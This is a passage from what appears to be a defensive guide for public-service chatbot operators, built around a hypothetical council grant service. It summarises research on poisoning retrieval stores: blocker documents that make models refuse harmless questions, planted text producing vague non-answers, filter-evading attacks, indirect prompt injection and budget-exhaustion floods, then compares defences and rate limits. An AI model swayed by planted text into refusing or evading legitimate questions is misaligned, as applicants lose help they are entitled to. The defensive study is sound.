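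One document made by this search blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that six small open models had answered before, even though the other four documents retrieved for each question were genuine. The same documents blocked at most 13% when reused on larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents made specifically for three commercial models blocked between one and three questions out of ten, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

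The method also has practical weaknesses. Producing one document takes about 5,000 trial answers, and the attacker must change the document in the store before each trial or work on a copy of the system. The resulting document is gibberish, which a simple statistical filter can distinguish from normal prose. Rewording the question reduced the success rate to between 2% and 16%. Each document affected only the question it was made for, unlike the trigger-word documents described earlier.

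Attackers may find it easier to stop a more cautious model from answering. Llama 2 7B, the most vulnerable of the six models, scored best on one widely used safety benchmark. Shafran and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones when a document raises doubts. They compared only a few models, but buyers shouldn't treat a high safety score as evidence that a chatbot will keep answering.

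*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a chatbot give replies that sound helpful but don't answer the question. Users may not realise that something is missing, as they would with a refusal. The attacker's program drafts a text to plant, has a second model score how useful the chatbot's reply is, and revises the text until the reply is vague without being a refusal. Planting one document per question succeeded more than 79% of the time, and fewer than 15% of replies were outright refusals. The main tests used small, older models. The planted texts read like normal prose, so the statistical filter that catches gibberish misses them.

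In Ardenshire, a student who asked whether they were eligible for the hardship grant might read that eligibility depends on individual circumstances and that sources differ, when in fact they are eligible.

Neither blocked answers nor vague replies would stand out in a service's overall figures. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to GDS, so some unanswered questions are normal. If 1% of those within its scope concern one benefit and an attacker blocks every answer about it, the overall rate falls only to about 87%. Vague replies might not lower the rate at all, because they could count as answers.

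### Slowness, silence or cost

A public-service chatbot usually does more harm by failing to answer questions about one benefit than by answering slowly. GDS found that users accepted GOV.UK Chat's usual wait, although simulating faster answers raised satisfaction. A one-minute wait would annoy people, but they would know something was wrong and could telephone. If the chatbot says it has no information about whether students can get a grant, someone may conclude that students can't apply, and may not learn otherwise until applications have closed.

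Extra spending does not directly harm users until the budget runs out, at which point the chatbot stops answering all questions. The date this happens matters more than the amount spent. Applications for Ardenshire's grant open on 5 January. If an attacker starts sending one question a second that morning, on top of normal traffic, the month's £6,000 will run out on 8 January, with six full days left to apply.

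These studies ran experiments on models and test systems, so their results show what is possible but give little evidence of how often public services face such attacks. GDS's account of the pilots includes a count of jailbreak attempts but no figure for attempts to exhaust the service. GDS reports that the system coped comfortably with demand, but the app pilot received only 2,670 questions in four weeks, fewer than 100 a day.

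Outside government, the signs of trouble described earlier are text planted to make AI systems produce endless output, and website chatbots that stopped working when their quota ran out for unknown reasons. A public body might also struggle to tell an attack from ordinary demand, because a flood of sensible questions in the week a grant opens could come from an attacker or from real applicants.

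## Protecting the document store

A false text changes an answer only if it enters the index, the search returns it and the model repeats it. An operator can add controls at each step. Controls on what enters the index are mostly ordinary editorial and IT work, and researchers have hardly measured how well they work. Success rates have been published for the later controls, but most were measured on general-knowledge questions that a model can often answer without any documents.

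### At the entrance

An allow-list names the sources the indexing program may take text from. Listing whole domains is too broad, because an entry for a council's website also lets in its events calendar and neglected upload folder. Ardenshire's team could instead list the addresses of its 40 councils' benefits pages, and accept web pages but not PDFs. The chatbot could then no longer use leaflets that exist only as PDFs, and someone would have to update the list whenever a council reorganised its site.

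On GOV.UK, publishing a page also sends it to the chatbot's index. An operator can separate the two permissions by requiring someone with a different account to approve each page before it is indexed. An intruder with one stolen login could then change the website but not the chatbot's answers. Approval would delay corrections as well as attacks, so Ardenshire's team might require it only for new pages and edits that affect a figure in its register, and let other edits through.

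The second person has to check the claim against its legal source, because planted text is hard to recognise by its style. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), ten people with experience in language research rated 600 documents. They flagged as suspicious 15% of Qian's planted documents, 7% of the genuine ones and 57% of those from the older PoisonedRAG attack.

Signed provenance is a record of where a text came from, with a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. The publishing system signs each approved version. The indexing program checks the signature and stores the address, approving account, time and write path with every chunk to help staff trace a bad answer to its source. Signing stops an intruder who can write to the index but cannot approve pages, and it would expose a rates file that someone altered on its way from Ardenshire's supplier. It does not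 stop someone with a genuine account from approving a false figure. Most council websites sign nothing, so for them the program can record only the address, the date and a fingerprint of the text.

Software can find hidden text by turning each file into an image, reading the words off the image and comparing them with what the loader extracted. A person then reviews any words that only the loader found. Text recognition makes mistakes with tables and small print, which will cause false alarms. Some invisible text is also legitimate, such as the picture descriptions that websites provide for blind users.

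Files from the public should be quarantined in separate storage that has no public address and that the indexing program's account cannot read. If a consultation response contains a useful fact, an editor can check it and add it to the official guidance. Ardenshire's chatbot would no longer be able to summarise what people said about a proposal, but a separate search tool could do that without mixing opinions into benefits advice.

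### Choosing what the model reads

A chatbot can rank sources by authority using weights, as GOV.UK Chat does, or a fixed rule. Under a fixed rule, Ardenshire's chatbot would take eligibility, rates and deadlines only from the agency's guidance, and use council pages for office hours and local schemes. A planted council page about students and the hardship grant would then never reach the model. The rule would also exclude a council page that correctly describes a local exception.

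A limit on chunks per source stops one poorly maintained website from filling the top-k results with versions of the same false claim. The limit should apply only to outside sources, because official guidance often has a rule in one chunk and its exceptions in the next two. An attacker who can place files on several websites can get around the limit.

Extra correct texts weakened simple attacks in the tests described earlier, and enough of them can weaken persuasive ones too. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences, with GPT-4o mini reading the top five texts. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Adding a medium number of texts with the correct answers cut its success rate to 11%, and adding a large number cut it to 3%. The same additions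 cut the success rate of the more persuasive version of CorruptRAG from 88% to 50% and 20%, respectively.

If editors state each rule only once, an operator could add redundancy by indexing several wordings of each high-harm rule, all generated from the register so that they change together. Nobody has tested this on a government store. It would not help against an attacker who alters the register, because every wording would repeat the error.

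### Filters for suspicious text

Many filters use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $R$ of $|R|$ words, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate it as

$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid r_{<i}),$$

where $p(r_i \mid r_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. Gibberish scores high. Their filter, RAGuard, fetches three times as many texts as the model will read and splits each one in half. It removes a text if the halves have very different scores, if either score is unusually high, or if the text is suspiciously similar to the question. This suits PoisonedRAG, whose texts consist of two parts joined together, one of them a copy of the question.

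In Cheng and colleagues' tests, RAGuard raised accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack from zero to at least 97%. Without an attack, it wrongly removed 2% to 6% of genuine texts, and it added little delay. The limit on similarity comes from 1,000 randomly chosen texts, which is hard to explain because almost any passage that answers the question should exceed a limit set that way. A buyer should ask how the supplier sets this limit.

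Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use word density to detect planted texts. A small model drafts an answer from each retrieved text. The filter, FilterRAG, counts how often words related to the question or the draft occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in it. It removes texts that score above a threshold. A threshold set too low discards genuine texts and one set too high lets planted texts through, so a second version, ML-FilterRAG, uses a trained classifier that weighs density together with perplexity and other features.

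This filter could flag good government writing. For example, a help page might have the heading "Can full-time students get the winter hardship grant?" and the text "Full-time students can get the winter hardship grant." All 16 words relate to the question, but only eight are distinct, so the density is 2. The page would need more repetition to look much more suspicious.

Attackers can also word their planted texts to evade the filter. Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two such adaptive attacks, in which GPT-4 or human writers reworded the texts, and its detection accuracy stayed between 92% and 99%. But neither attack used the filter's scores to choose the wording, which anyone with a copy of the filter could do.

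Qian's attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the question and changes several words at a time, keeping versions that stay close to the question and below a perplexity limit. It then adds the false claim in the passage's style. One such text per question ranked in the top ten for 85% of questions and changed the answer given by Llama 2 7B, an older model, for 57.5%. A perplexity check caught 9% of the texts, GPT-4 used as a filter caught 14%, and a simplified RAGuard-style detector trained on examples of an older attack caught 34%.

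Perplexity checks did no better in the benchmark. PoisonedRAG's success rate was almost unchanged, at 60%, and even the gibberish blocker documents described earlier succeeded 63% of the time with the check, compared with 59% without it. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexity scores of planted and genuine texts overlap considerably.

Reranking is a partial remedy. A second model reads the question and each passage together, then reorders the passages. Reranking cut the success rate of Qian's attack from 57.5% to 46.8% and added about 120 milliseconds. When Qian optimised the planted texts against the reranker too, the success rate rose to 51.2%.

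### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads all the passages together, one planted text can persuade it to disregard the others. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by keeping the passages apart:

1. The search returns the top-k passages, ten in most of the tests.
2. The model answers the question once from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't cover it.
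3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
4. It discards the keywords with low counts.
5. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A second version combines the answers one token at a time by adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage.

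For multiple-choice questions, a vote replaces steps 3 to 5. Suppose two of ten passages are planted and give a false income limit. If the other eight all give the true limit, the true limit wins eight votes to two. If only one genuine passage covers the topic, the other seven produce "I don't know" and the false limit wins two votes to one.

The researchers can also prove when an attack must fail. Suppose an attacker pushes $k'$ planted passages into the top-k, which leaves $k - k'$ genuine ones. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes among these and the runner-up has $v_2$, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

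$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. When eight genuine passages agree, the margin is eight, well above two. With only one genuine passage, the margin is one, so a single planted passage is enough to void the guarantee.

Free-text answers need a threshold as well. In the tests with short answers, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least a fifth of the answers given or in at least three, whichever was fewer. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so a false figure that appears in one answer is discarded, but one that appears in two reaches the final prompt along with the true figure. Protecting against two planted passages requires a higher threshold, which also discards more genuine detail.

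Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one passage in ten was planted. They could certify none when five in ten were planted. These certified rates are minimums, and the attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time.

The certificate applies only to a set of test questions, because calculating it requires the correct answers and the genuine passages. An operator cannot use it to check whether a live answer is safe. It also counts each passage separately, so a planted page that the system splits into three passages can supply three votes. A limit of one passage per outside website prevents this, because an attacker then needs a separate website for each vote.

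For a benefits service, the bigger problem may be that each passage has to answer the question alone. If one passage gives the rule and another the exception, no answer based on a single passage is complete. Xiang and colleagues mention this limit, and their results for longer texts show some loss of quality. With Mistral 7B, their system's short biographies scored 65 out of 100, compared with 78 for an ordinary RAG system.

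The extra calls cost money. Suppose the 4,000 tokens that Ardenshire's answer call reads consist of 1,000 tokens of instructions and ten passages of 300 each. Ten separate calls would read 13,000 tokens and the final call another 1,000. If each separate answer is 50 tokens long, answering a question costs 4.2p instead of 1.7p, and a flood of questions uses up the monthly budget two and a half times as fast.

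### Checking passages against each other

RobustRAG compares answers, whereas ReliabilityRAG compares the passages themselves. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of passages in which no two contradict each other, according to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If two planted passages supported each other and contradicted a single genuine page, it would presumably still keep the planted ones.

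TrustRAG first sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster if its texts are suspiciously similar, because several texts planted for one question tend to be alike. The model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages and selects which information to use.

The first stage does little against a single planted text, which has no near-copies to form a cluster with. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, one PoisonedRAG text succeeded 39% of the time without a defence, 35% with the first stage and 4% with both stages. Almost all the protection came from the second stage, which relies on the model's own knowledge, and GPT-4o could answer 64% to 80% of the test questions without any documents. The second stage would help much less with questions about a new local grant,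 or on a service like GOV.UK Chat that tells its model to use only official guidance.

The next table uses the benchmark's results for Natural Questions, where most of the top five search results were planted texts. The attack is the more persuasive version of CorruptRAG. The accuracy without poisoning comes from the results for Phantom, the trigger-word attack, because the search never returned Phantom's planted documents in this test. The times are from Zhou and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B.

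| Defence | Signal it relies on | Attack success | Accuracy with no planted text retrieved | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 99% | 1× |
| Perplexity filter | Unusual wording | 89% | 96% | Not measured |
| Rewording the question | None; it aims to disrupt retrieval | 83% | 69% | Not measured |
| InstructRAG | The model's explanation of how the passages support the answer | 62% | 98% | 1.4× |
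| AstuteRAG | The model's own knowledge | 69% | 95% | 1.9× |
| RobustRAG | Agreement among separate answers | 26% | 84% | 11.7× |
| TrustRAG | Clusters, then the model's own knowledge | 4% | 82% | 2.2× |

RobustRAG and TrustRAG reduced the attack most, but they also lowered accuracy by 15 and 17 percentage points when there was no attack. Rewording the question was the only defence that lowered accuracy more, and it barely reduced the attack. Zhou and colleagues instead report that TrustRAG raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean questions from 76% to 84%. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the competing defence RAGuard, found that TrustRAG discarded between 21% and 47% of genuine texts even without an attack. Both findings could be right if the model's own knowledge makes up for the lost texts on familiar questions. On a benefits site, however, one of the lost texts might be the only page about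 an exception.

The delay that RobustRAG adds is also disputed. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal response time. The delay probably depends on whether the separate calls run at the same time, so an operator should measure it on its own hardware.

InstructRAG reduced the success rate of three blocker-document attacks from between 59% and 87% to at most 7%, although it looks weak in the table. It requires one model call and modest extra time. A prompt that makes the model explain its evidence is therefore worth trying on any service.

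The benchmark does not include RAGuard, FilterRAG or RAGDefender, a newer filter that also looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved passages. A supplier offering one of these should be able to show results from the same attacks, along with accuracy on clean questions.

Combining defences helps, but not enough to rely on. Qian tested a combination of keyword search, reranking and a vote among separate answers against the SilentRetrieval texts. With five passages, the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 25.6%, but responses took six times as long as normal. With ten, the rate fell to 21.3% and responses took eleven times as long. Qian did not adapt the attack to the vote, so a determined attacker might do better.

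### What NIST chose for its own chatbot

NIST, the US standards agency, has built a prototype chatbot for staff at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as of April 2025. It answers questions about the agency's security guidance and searches only NIST publications. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, runs on NIST's own hardware, and only trusted users on the internal network can reach it.

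Before indexing, software splits each PDF into pages and stores the file name, web address and page number with the text, so each answer can cite the exact page. This takes little effort, and users can check one page much faster than a 200-page document. A public service that stores documents from several publishers could also name the publisher beside each citation, so that users see when an answer comes from a council rather than the benefits agency.

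The model answers from the first of the top three chunks, then revises its answer after reading each of the other two. This is almost the reverse of RobustRAG, because a planted chunk in third place can change the answer built from the first two. Text that calls the earlier answer outdated would suit this attack well.

After the last revision, the same model checks whether the chunks support the answer, and users don't see an answer that fails. This check catches invented answers but, like GDS's groundedness measure, passes a false answer if a planted chunk supports it.

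NIST also filters inputs and outputs to reduce prompt injection. Many operators go further by labelling retrieved text to separate it from their own instructions and telling the model to treat it only as information. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the model may still follow instructions in the retrieved text, and the labels do not stop it from repeating a false deadline it finds there.

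Booth and colleagues list poisoned data among the threats, but they were still only considering fuller logging of security events. They acknowledge that invented answers can still get through. They tested the chatbot on about 100 questions and used another model to mark most of the answers, but found that this model often gave some credit to empty ones. They kept the public out for security reasons and planned more testing before any release. An operator that copies the design for a public website still has a closed document store but no longer restricts who can ask questions.

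### Priorities for each kind of store

In an edited document store such as GOV.UK Chat's, the most damaging attack is an edit to a genuine page. Operators should first introduce separate approval for high-harm changes and the register of figures, then signed versions. Votes and filters are less urgent because they do little against an altered figure.

The easiest way to improve a crawled document store is to crawl fewer websites, using an allow-list. The next measures to add are a rule that answers about eligibility and money draw only on official guidance, a check for hidden text, and a limit on the number of chunks from each website. Filters are more useful for flagging odd texts for human review than for blocking them, because blocking can remove genuine pages from answers. Generating answers from separate sources and taking a vote makes sense only for topics that several independent sites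 cover.

With live web search, the operator can't check pages before the chatbot retrieves them. Restricting search to an allow-list of sites makes it similar to a crawled store, and saving a copy of every page the model reads makes later investigation possible. RobustRAG fits best here, because many websites repeat the answers to popular questions, and Xiang and colleagues designed it with web search in mind. But a new local grant may have only one reliable page. For any figure in the register, the chatbot should use its own store, not the web. If the service can't enforce that, it should leave live search off.

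Ardenshire's team can remove the consultation archive from the store, restrict the crawl to listed benefits pages and refuse PDFs without buying anything. These changes would block the routes used by the fake helpline PDF and the blocker document in its threat table. An employee could still lower the income limit, and the second approver and the register are the controls most likely to stop that edit.

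## Limiting consumption while keeping the service open

Ardenshire's chatbot has to accept questions from anyone, however well the team protects the document store. The team can only limit how much work the chatbot does per question, per person or per day. Every limit also affects real applicants, and a strict one can turn away as many of them as an attack would.

### At the edge of the network

A traffic filter in front of the website blocks malformed requests and absorbs large, crude floods, but it misses a script that sends well-formed questions about benefits at a moderate rate, even if each one takes an unusual amount of computation to answer.

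CAPTCHAs are a poor next step because they make a service harder for some people to use, including disabled people, and some bots get through anyway. British government guidance, *Using CAPTCHAs* (2017), forbids them unless a service has detected suspicious activity and has evidence that the alternatives will not work. Similar guidance from Canada's Yukon government suggests limiting requests and connections, or using honey pots, such as form fields that people cannot see but simple bots fill in.

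A limit per network address stops one machine from sending thousands of questions, but an attacker with hundreds of addresses can get around it. It also hurts people who share an address, such as those in libraries, shelters and offices. If 30 people in a library each ask three questions in an hour, a limit of 20 questions per hour per address refuses 70 of their 90 questions.

Mobile phone users often share addresses too. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or thousands of customers of one internet provider can appear under a single address. Websites that use the security company Cloudflare limited such addresses three times as often as other addresses, even though bots sent a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses (7% on average, compared with 13.1%). A per-address limit therefore has to be higher than what the busiest genuine shared address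 needs, which makes it too high to stop a distributed attack.

### For and against sign-in

Sign-in lets the operator set a limit for each person, so people in the same library no longer use up each other's allowance. GOV.UK Chat requires an account. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* says that a code linked to the account shows how much each person uses the service. An attacker needs many accounts to get round the limit, and the operator can suspend those accounts.

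However, the same code links a person's conversations. Someone with questions about debt, immigration or leaving a violent partner may not want that record to exist. Other people have no smartphone or email address, or cannot prove their identity. Such people are probably more common among applicants for a hardship grant than in the general population. Sign-in also adds a system that can fail, and it doesn't stop an attacker who buys stolen accounts.

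Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways to protect signed-in users of a shared image-recognition service in *GateDrain*. The attackers were all anonymous and used either 25 or 250 identities, with the same total load. The waits below are 99th percentiles, so 99% of accepted requests waited no longer.

| Control | Signed-in users' wait, 25 attacking identities | Signed-in users' wait, 250 identities | All genuine users' wait, 250 identities | Genuine anonymous requests refused, 250 identities |
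|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 s | 1.74 s | 1.74 s | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity | 0.25 s | 1.73 s | 1.73 s | 1.8% |
| Reserved capacity | 0.89 s | 0.89 s | 0.88 s | 1.9% |
| Priority for signed-in users | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 5.26 s | 0.8% |
| All three | 0.08 s | 0.08 s | 1.60 s | 2.8% |
| All three, plus a cap on all anonymous traffic | 0.07 s | 0.07 s | 0.09 s | 52.1% |

The limit per identity fails against 250 identities for a simple reason. If each identity has an allowance of $B$ requests that refills at $R$ per second, then $n$ identities can together send up to

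$$n(B + RW)$$

requests in $W$ seconds, which grows with $n$. A cap on the whole anonymous group does not grow, but it cannot tell attackers from genuine users, so it refused half the genuine requests. Priority for signed-in users had a price even without an attack. With all three controls in place, anonymous users' longest waits rose from 0.17 to 0.26 seconds.

Waits would be much longer for a chatbot than in the simulation, which also left out attackers with stolen accounts. The trade-off should still apply, because it comes from sharing limited capacity. In the simulated service, a weaker model on the user's device answered refused requests. A chatbot needs a similar fallback for people whose requests it refuses.

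For Ardenshire, optional sign-in is the better choice. People who sign in get a personal allowance and some reserved capacity. Anonymous users get a separate share, and ordinary search when that share is full. Library staff and shelter workers get accounts so they can ask on someone's behalf. Compulsory sign-in does less harm on a service like GOV.UK Chat, because anyone can read the same guidance on the website.

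### Counting cost instead of questions

At Ardenshire's prices, a limit of 20 questions an hour lets a user run up 34p an hour in charges with ordinary questions, or £6.66 if each question produces a 32,000-token answer. The allowance should therefore count tokens, weighted by price. The cost of an answer can be calculated only once it is complete, so a user could start fifty questions before the first deduction. Limiting each user to two questions at a time prevents this.

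A cap on question length stops very long inputs and nothing else. It can be generous, because an extra 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, costs about 0.6p if three of the model calls process them. People who write that much may be describing an eviction, an illness and a lost job in one message, and they may need the answer most. The page should warn them as they approach the limit and keep what they have typed, because silently cutting the text could remove the actual question. In a long chat, the system can send the model only the latest exchanges instead of ending the conversation.

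Software can enforce a limit on the length of answers and reasoning during generation. This limit always holds and works without detecting an attack. It stops endless outputs and limits the damage from decoy problems in planted documents, but it does not reduce the computation needed to read the prompt or stop a flood of short questions. Asking the model to be brief is less reliable because the model may not comply, although the survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues cites a method that shortened responses by about 48% by asking for concise reasoning.

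Honest users with complicated questions also run into these caps. If an answer reaches a cap, the chatbot should show the source page and the helpline number instead of the unfinished text. A service that mostly looks up rules can switch reasoning off if tests show no loss of accuracy.

A timeout frees capacity when an answer takes too long, but it doesn't limit the number of quick requests. It has to cancel the model call as well as end the user's wait, or the supplier may go on generating text and charging for it. The software should not retry automatically after a timeout, because that repeats the most expensive work.

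Some chatbots let the model keep searching or calling other tools until it has enough information, and a planted document could keep that loop going. A limit on the number of calls stops the loop, but six calls that each write 4,000 tokens still cost 24p for the written tokens alone. According to the survey, separate caps for each stage do not add up to a limit for the whole system. The software needs a running total for each question across all calls.

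Ardenshire's editors could approve cached answers to the thirty most common questions. The chatbot can then answer those questions without a model call, which reduces the load from both repetitive floods and genuine surges. An attacker can avoid the cache by varying the wording. Matching on similar meaning would catch more questions, but it might give a part-time student the answer for full-time students. The system must also delete a cached answer whenever its source page changes, or the chatbot could keep giving a false answer after the page has been corrected.

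### When the money runs out

Suppose a larger service has a cap of £5,000 a day on its model spending, and an attacker sends ten questions a second that cost 10p each. The attack costs £1 a second and exhausts the cap in 83 minutes. If it starts at midnight and a hard stop switches the chatbot off, nobody can use it for the remaining 22 hours and 37 minutes of the day. The attacker has turned a cost attack into an outage and can repeat it the next day.

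The table compares three responses to an attack that runs from 9:00 to midnight. It leaves out the cost of genuine questions.

| Response | What users get | Cost of the attack by midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only, and nobody acts | Full answers all day, if capacity and quota hold | £54,000 |
| Hard stop at £5,000 | Full answers until 10:23, then nothing | £5,000 |
| Staged fallback | Full answers until 9:42, a cheaper model until 15:15, then search and a phone number | £4,500 |

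In the staged version, the service switches to the cheaper model after spending £2,500, and the same attack questions then cost 1p each. It switches to search when spending reaches £4,500. The last £500 is reserved for signed-in users and advisers, and would pay for about 29,000 questions at Ardenshire's normal cost per question.

An alarm does not inconvenience users, but it helps only if someone on duty knows what to switch off. A hard stop protects public money and should come last, after the fallbacks. The operator should ask its supplier how quickly spending appears in the total, and whether the "budget limit" stops requests or only sends an email.

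The cheaper model needs its own accuracy test. The Government Digital Service (GDS) raised GOV.UK Chat's accuracy from 76% to 90%, partly through improvements in the underlying models, so a cheaper model could undo some of that gain. Many of the answers GDS counted as inaccurate covered only part of the question, a fault users can easily miss. An attacker might also flood the service to push users onto a model that is more easily misled by planted documents.

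Ordinary search needs no language model, and the GOV.UK app already offers it alongside Chat. This search should match keywords, because a search that uses embeddings can also run out of quota. When GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's models, OpenAI set separate per-minute limits for embedding calls and language model calls, according to *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024).

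A phone line helps people who cannot find or understand the right page, but staff can answer only a limited number of calls. Some British government call centres already take about 100,000 a day, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. If one in ten of Ardenshire's 10,000 daily questions became a six-minute call, the agency would need 100 extra hours of staff time a day. The chatbot should therefore offer search first, with the phone number visible beside it from the start.

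### Circuit breakers and separate services

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. For example, if a fifth of Ardenshire's model calls fail within a minute, the breaker could send every question to search for two minutes, then try a few on the model before sending it all questions again. This stops requests that are likely to fail from queuing up. It does not protect the budget, because expensive calls that succeed don't trip the breaker. An attacker who can cause enough failures can also trip it.

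*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, with circuit breakers for individual conversations and for the whole system. The conversation-level breaker restricts a conversation to safe replies or ends it after a set number of safety violations. The system-level breaker reduces what the whole system can do and adds human oversight if many conversations look like a coordinated attack. The design also isolates each conversation so that a successful attack on one cannot affect the others. If a safety check fails, the chatbot refuses to answer.

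Patil tested four of the seven layers in a simulation with 1,436 scenarios. Those four layers detected 72.9% of the attacks, which were jailbreaks, injections and other harmful requests. None of the attacks tried to exhaust the service, and the simulation included neither the breakers nor the isolation. Both breakers respond to signs of manipulation, so a flood of harmless-looking, resource-intensive questions might not trip either.

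The errors matter for fair access. The system would have blocked 14% of the harmless longer conversations about government services and none of the other harmless scenarios, an overall rate of 2.9%. Patil had put security-related wording into many of these conversations to make the test harder, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. But Patil expects the layer that looks for unusual behaviour to flag some people with cognitive disabilities and some who are not writing in their first language. The full design would cost an estimated 2.1 times as much as an unprotected model call, so a flood of requests that got through would use up the budget about twice as fast.

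Isolation between services is simpler and more clearly worthwhile. If the region also runs chatbots for planning and school admissions, each of the three should have its own key, quota and spending limit with the supplier. Indexing needs a separate allowance too, because a large update to the document store could otherwise use up the embedding calls that users' questions need. The drawback is that one service cannot borrow another's unused quota, unless the operator guarantees each a minimum and shares the rest.

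### Starting limits

Each service needs its own limits. Ardenshire's team should measure at least four weeks of normal use, add figures from the last time the grant was open, and remove obvious attacks from the data. It can then run each limit for a week without enforcing it and read a sample of the questions it would have stopped. Load tests before launch will show whether the system can handle the traffic the limits allow.

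The measurements may show that genuine demand alone would exceed the budget, which no limit can solve. When the hardship grant was last open, the chatbot received 25,000 questions a day, which would now cost about £420. Ten such days and 21 normal ones would cost about £7,750, but the budget for January is £6,000. The team needs either more money for that month or a decision in advance about who gets the fallback.

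The limits also depend on each other. Eleven addresses each spending the permitted £7 an hour would together reach the cap on anonymous traffic, and other anonymous users would then get search instead of the chatbot.

| Limit | What to measure | Starting rule | Ardenshire's measurement | Starting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question length | Length that 99.9% of questions stay within | Double it | 600 tokens | 1,200 tokens |
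| Chat history sent to the model | Length that 99% of chats stay within | Use the same number | 8 exchanges | Latest 8 exchanges |
| Answer length | Longest answer that experts judged complete and no longer than necessary | Add a quarter | 800 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy with and without reasoning | Off unless it helps | No difference | Off |
| Model calls per question | Normal number | Add one | 4 | 5 |
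| Total cost of one question | Cost if the question, history and answer all reach their limits | Round up | 3.9p | 4p |
| Time per question | Time that 99.9% of answers stay within | Add half | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| One signed-in person | Hourly cost that 99.9% of users stay within | Double it | 25p | 50p an hour, two questions at a time |
| One network address | Hourly cost of the busiest genuine shared address | Double it | £3.50 | £7 an hour |
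| All anonymous users | Cost of the busiest genuine hour | Add half | £50 | £75 an hour, then search |
| Whole service | Cost of the busiest genuine day | 1.2 times for the cheaper model, 1.4 times for search | £420 | Cheaper model at £500, search and phone line at £590 |

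## Adversarial testing before launch

So far, Ardenshire's team has only calculated that its limits will hold and assumed that its controls on the document store will work. Before launch, testers should attack a private staging copy of the service and measure the results. They need to try poisoning documents and exhausting budgets as well as jailbreaks. The tests that governments have described publicly mostly omit poisoning and budget exhaustion.

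### What governments have published

GDS saw jailbreaks succeed in its own tests before GOV.UK Chat's first public pilot in 2024. It also used red teaming, in which testers attack a system on behalf of its owner. GDS says it worked on this with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another government team, and consulted red teams when designing the guardrails. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, also names Anthropic. In September 2025 the chatbot completed an IT health check, a security test that British public bodies commission for their systems.

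GDS reports in its transparency record that both AISI's assessment and the health check found the chatbot resilient overall, but that neither could rule out a successful jailbreak. This is consistent with AISI's other work, in which every system tested was still open to some form of bypass, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

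These accounts do not give the scope of the tests, the number of attacks tried or the weaknesses found. The transparency record lists only two risks, jailbreaks and inaccurate answers, and describes no test of poisoning or resource exhaustion. The health check may have covered some of these threats, because such checks usually include accounts and servers, but outsiders cannot tell.

A test in Singapore came closer to testing for poisoning. HTX, a government agency that develops technology for public safety, has an assistant that answers staff questions from documents they upload. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it in a staging environment, using 150 documents to check accuracy and 100 for attacks, according to the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing. Knovel measured the share of malicious documents that got past detection, which it called the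 attack success rate, and the share of legitimate documents that the system wrongly blocked. Both are needed because a filter that blocked every document would score perfectly against attacks.

The case study gives no results for either measure. Its attack success rate covers only detection, so it would not show whether a document that got through changed any answers. The case study also describes no test of resource exhaustion.

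New Zealand's government tested a RAG assistant for accuracy, tone and its reactions to aggressive users. Govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked* reports that the assistant sometimes used outdated information because it had no clear rules about which sources to trust. This supports ranking sources by authority, but the account does not mention poisoning or load.

Singapore's government and Google tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites. Testers exposed the agents to web pages where adverts could contain malicious instructions, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. *AI Agents*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, identifies this type of attack, called indirect prompt injection, as the most prominent cybersecurity risk in that project. The risk matters most for chatbots with live web search.

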